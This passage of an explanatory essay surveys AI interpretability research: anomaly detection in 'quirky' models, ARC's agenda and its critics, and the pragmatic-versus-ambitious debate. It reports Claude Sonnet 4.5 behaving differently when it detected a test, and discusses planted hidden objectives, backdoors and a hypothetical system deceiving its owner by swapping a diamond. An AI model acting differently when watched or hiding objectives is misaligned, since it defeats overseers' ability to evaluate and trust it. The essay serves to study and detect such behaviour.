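Small experiments have had mixed results. In the models that answer correctly for "Alice" and make systematic mistakes for "Bob", a detector has to notice when the model is using Bob's method. EleutherAI's *MAD research update* points out that Bob is sometimes right, so the model can give the same answer for a different reason, which makes this a fair small-scale version of the problem. Early results were good, but *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, a broader test from 2025, found no detector that worked across all models and tasks. It suggests that the methods may be useful where little is at stake, and that high-stakes uses probably need better detectors and better ways to evaluate them.

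The theory remains unfinished. Shallow Review's *Heuristic explanations* estimates that one to ten people work on it full time. It describes the current goal as predicting a network's outputs from its structure at least as accurately as running it on a sample of inputs would. This matters most for rare events. If a model does something terrible on one input in a billion, a million random tests will miss it 99.9% of the time, but a good enough explanation might show that it could happen.

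David Matolcsi worked at ARC for just over a year and came to doubt its agenda, for reasons set out in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*. One ARC researcher replied that a formal framework that really applied to neural networks would probably be useful for something, even if the larger plan failed. ARC has since noted that earlier descriptions of the agenda, including Matolcsi's, leave out much of what is now central. The new plan is to watch for structure as training adds it to a model, use that structure to improve an estimator of the model's behaviour, and then estimate something relevant to safety over the inputs the model is likely to receive.

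This could be a great advance on testing, but someone has to specify what the estimator should estimate. The owner understands the question "How often will the diamond be gone?", but the estimator needs it expressed in terms of the predictor's variables. In this respect the newer plan requires more than the original detector, which only had to detect that a reason had changed.

### Do we need to understand the whole model?

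In 2025, Neel Nanda and colleagues argued that researchers should instead stop aiming for completeness, an approach they called "pragmatic interpretability". In Barez and colleagues' summary of the position, researchers can do a great deal of good without fully understanding a model. They should choose tasks on today's models that resemble the ones that will matter later, measure success, and use whatever works, including methods that ignore the internals. The auditing game is one such task, because finding a planted objective is practice for finding one that arose by itself.

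In another example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved differently when it detected signs of a test. Researchers found a pattern they could add to its activations to suppress this awareness, then observed how the model behaved. They couldn't fully explain how it recognised tests, but they had a much better idea of what it would do when it thought nobody was testing it.

Leo Gao made the opposite case the same year. On this "ambitious" view, partial understanding can't guarantee the safety of future systems, because a dangerous mechanism may be in the part that nobody understands. Gao proposes that researchers begin with loose tests of whether their explanations are faithful, and adopt stricter ones as methods improve. The weakness of this approach is the time and effort it would take. ARC's researchers don't yet fully understand a network with 432 parameters, and Barez and colleagues warn that holding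 back useful systems until someone understands them completely could delay both their benefits and what people would learn from using them.

The pragmatic case seems stronger for decisions that developers have to make now. AuditBench showed that tools which look informative on their own can make an investigator perform worse, and nobody would have learned that without a measurable task. But a measurable task needs known answers. Success at finding planted behaviours shows how well a method finds things that people knew how to plant, and Sheshadri and colleagues caution that behaviours planted by a narrow round of training may be easier to find than ones that develop more diffusely.

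Ambitious interpretability has the advantage of offering a reason to stop looking. An engineer who can account for every transistor in a chip will notice one that serves no purpose, even without a list of suspicious circuits. Similarly, a full explanation of a neural network might expose a backdoor as a mechanism that plays no part in the rest of the explanation.

Accounting for every part of a model would be very useful, but it would reveal only the dangers that come from a separate part. Someone could explain every step of the SmartVault's predictor, rating model and search, and the system could still choose a plan that swaps the diamond for a fake.
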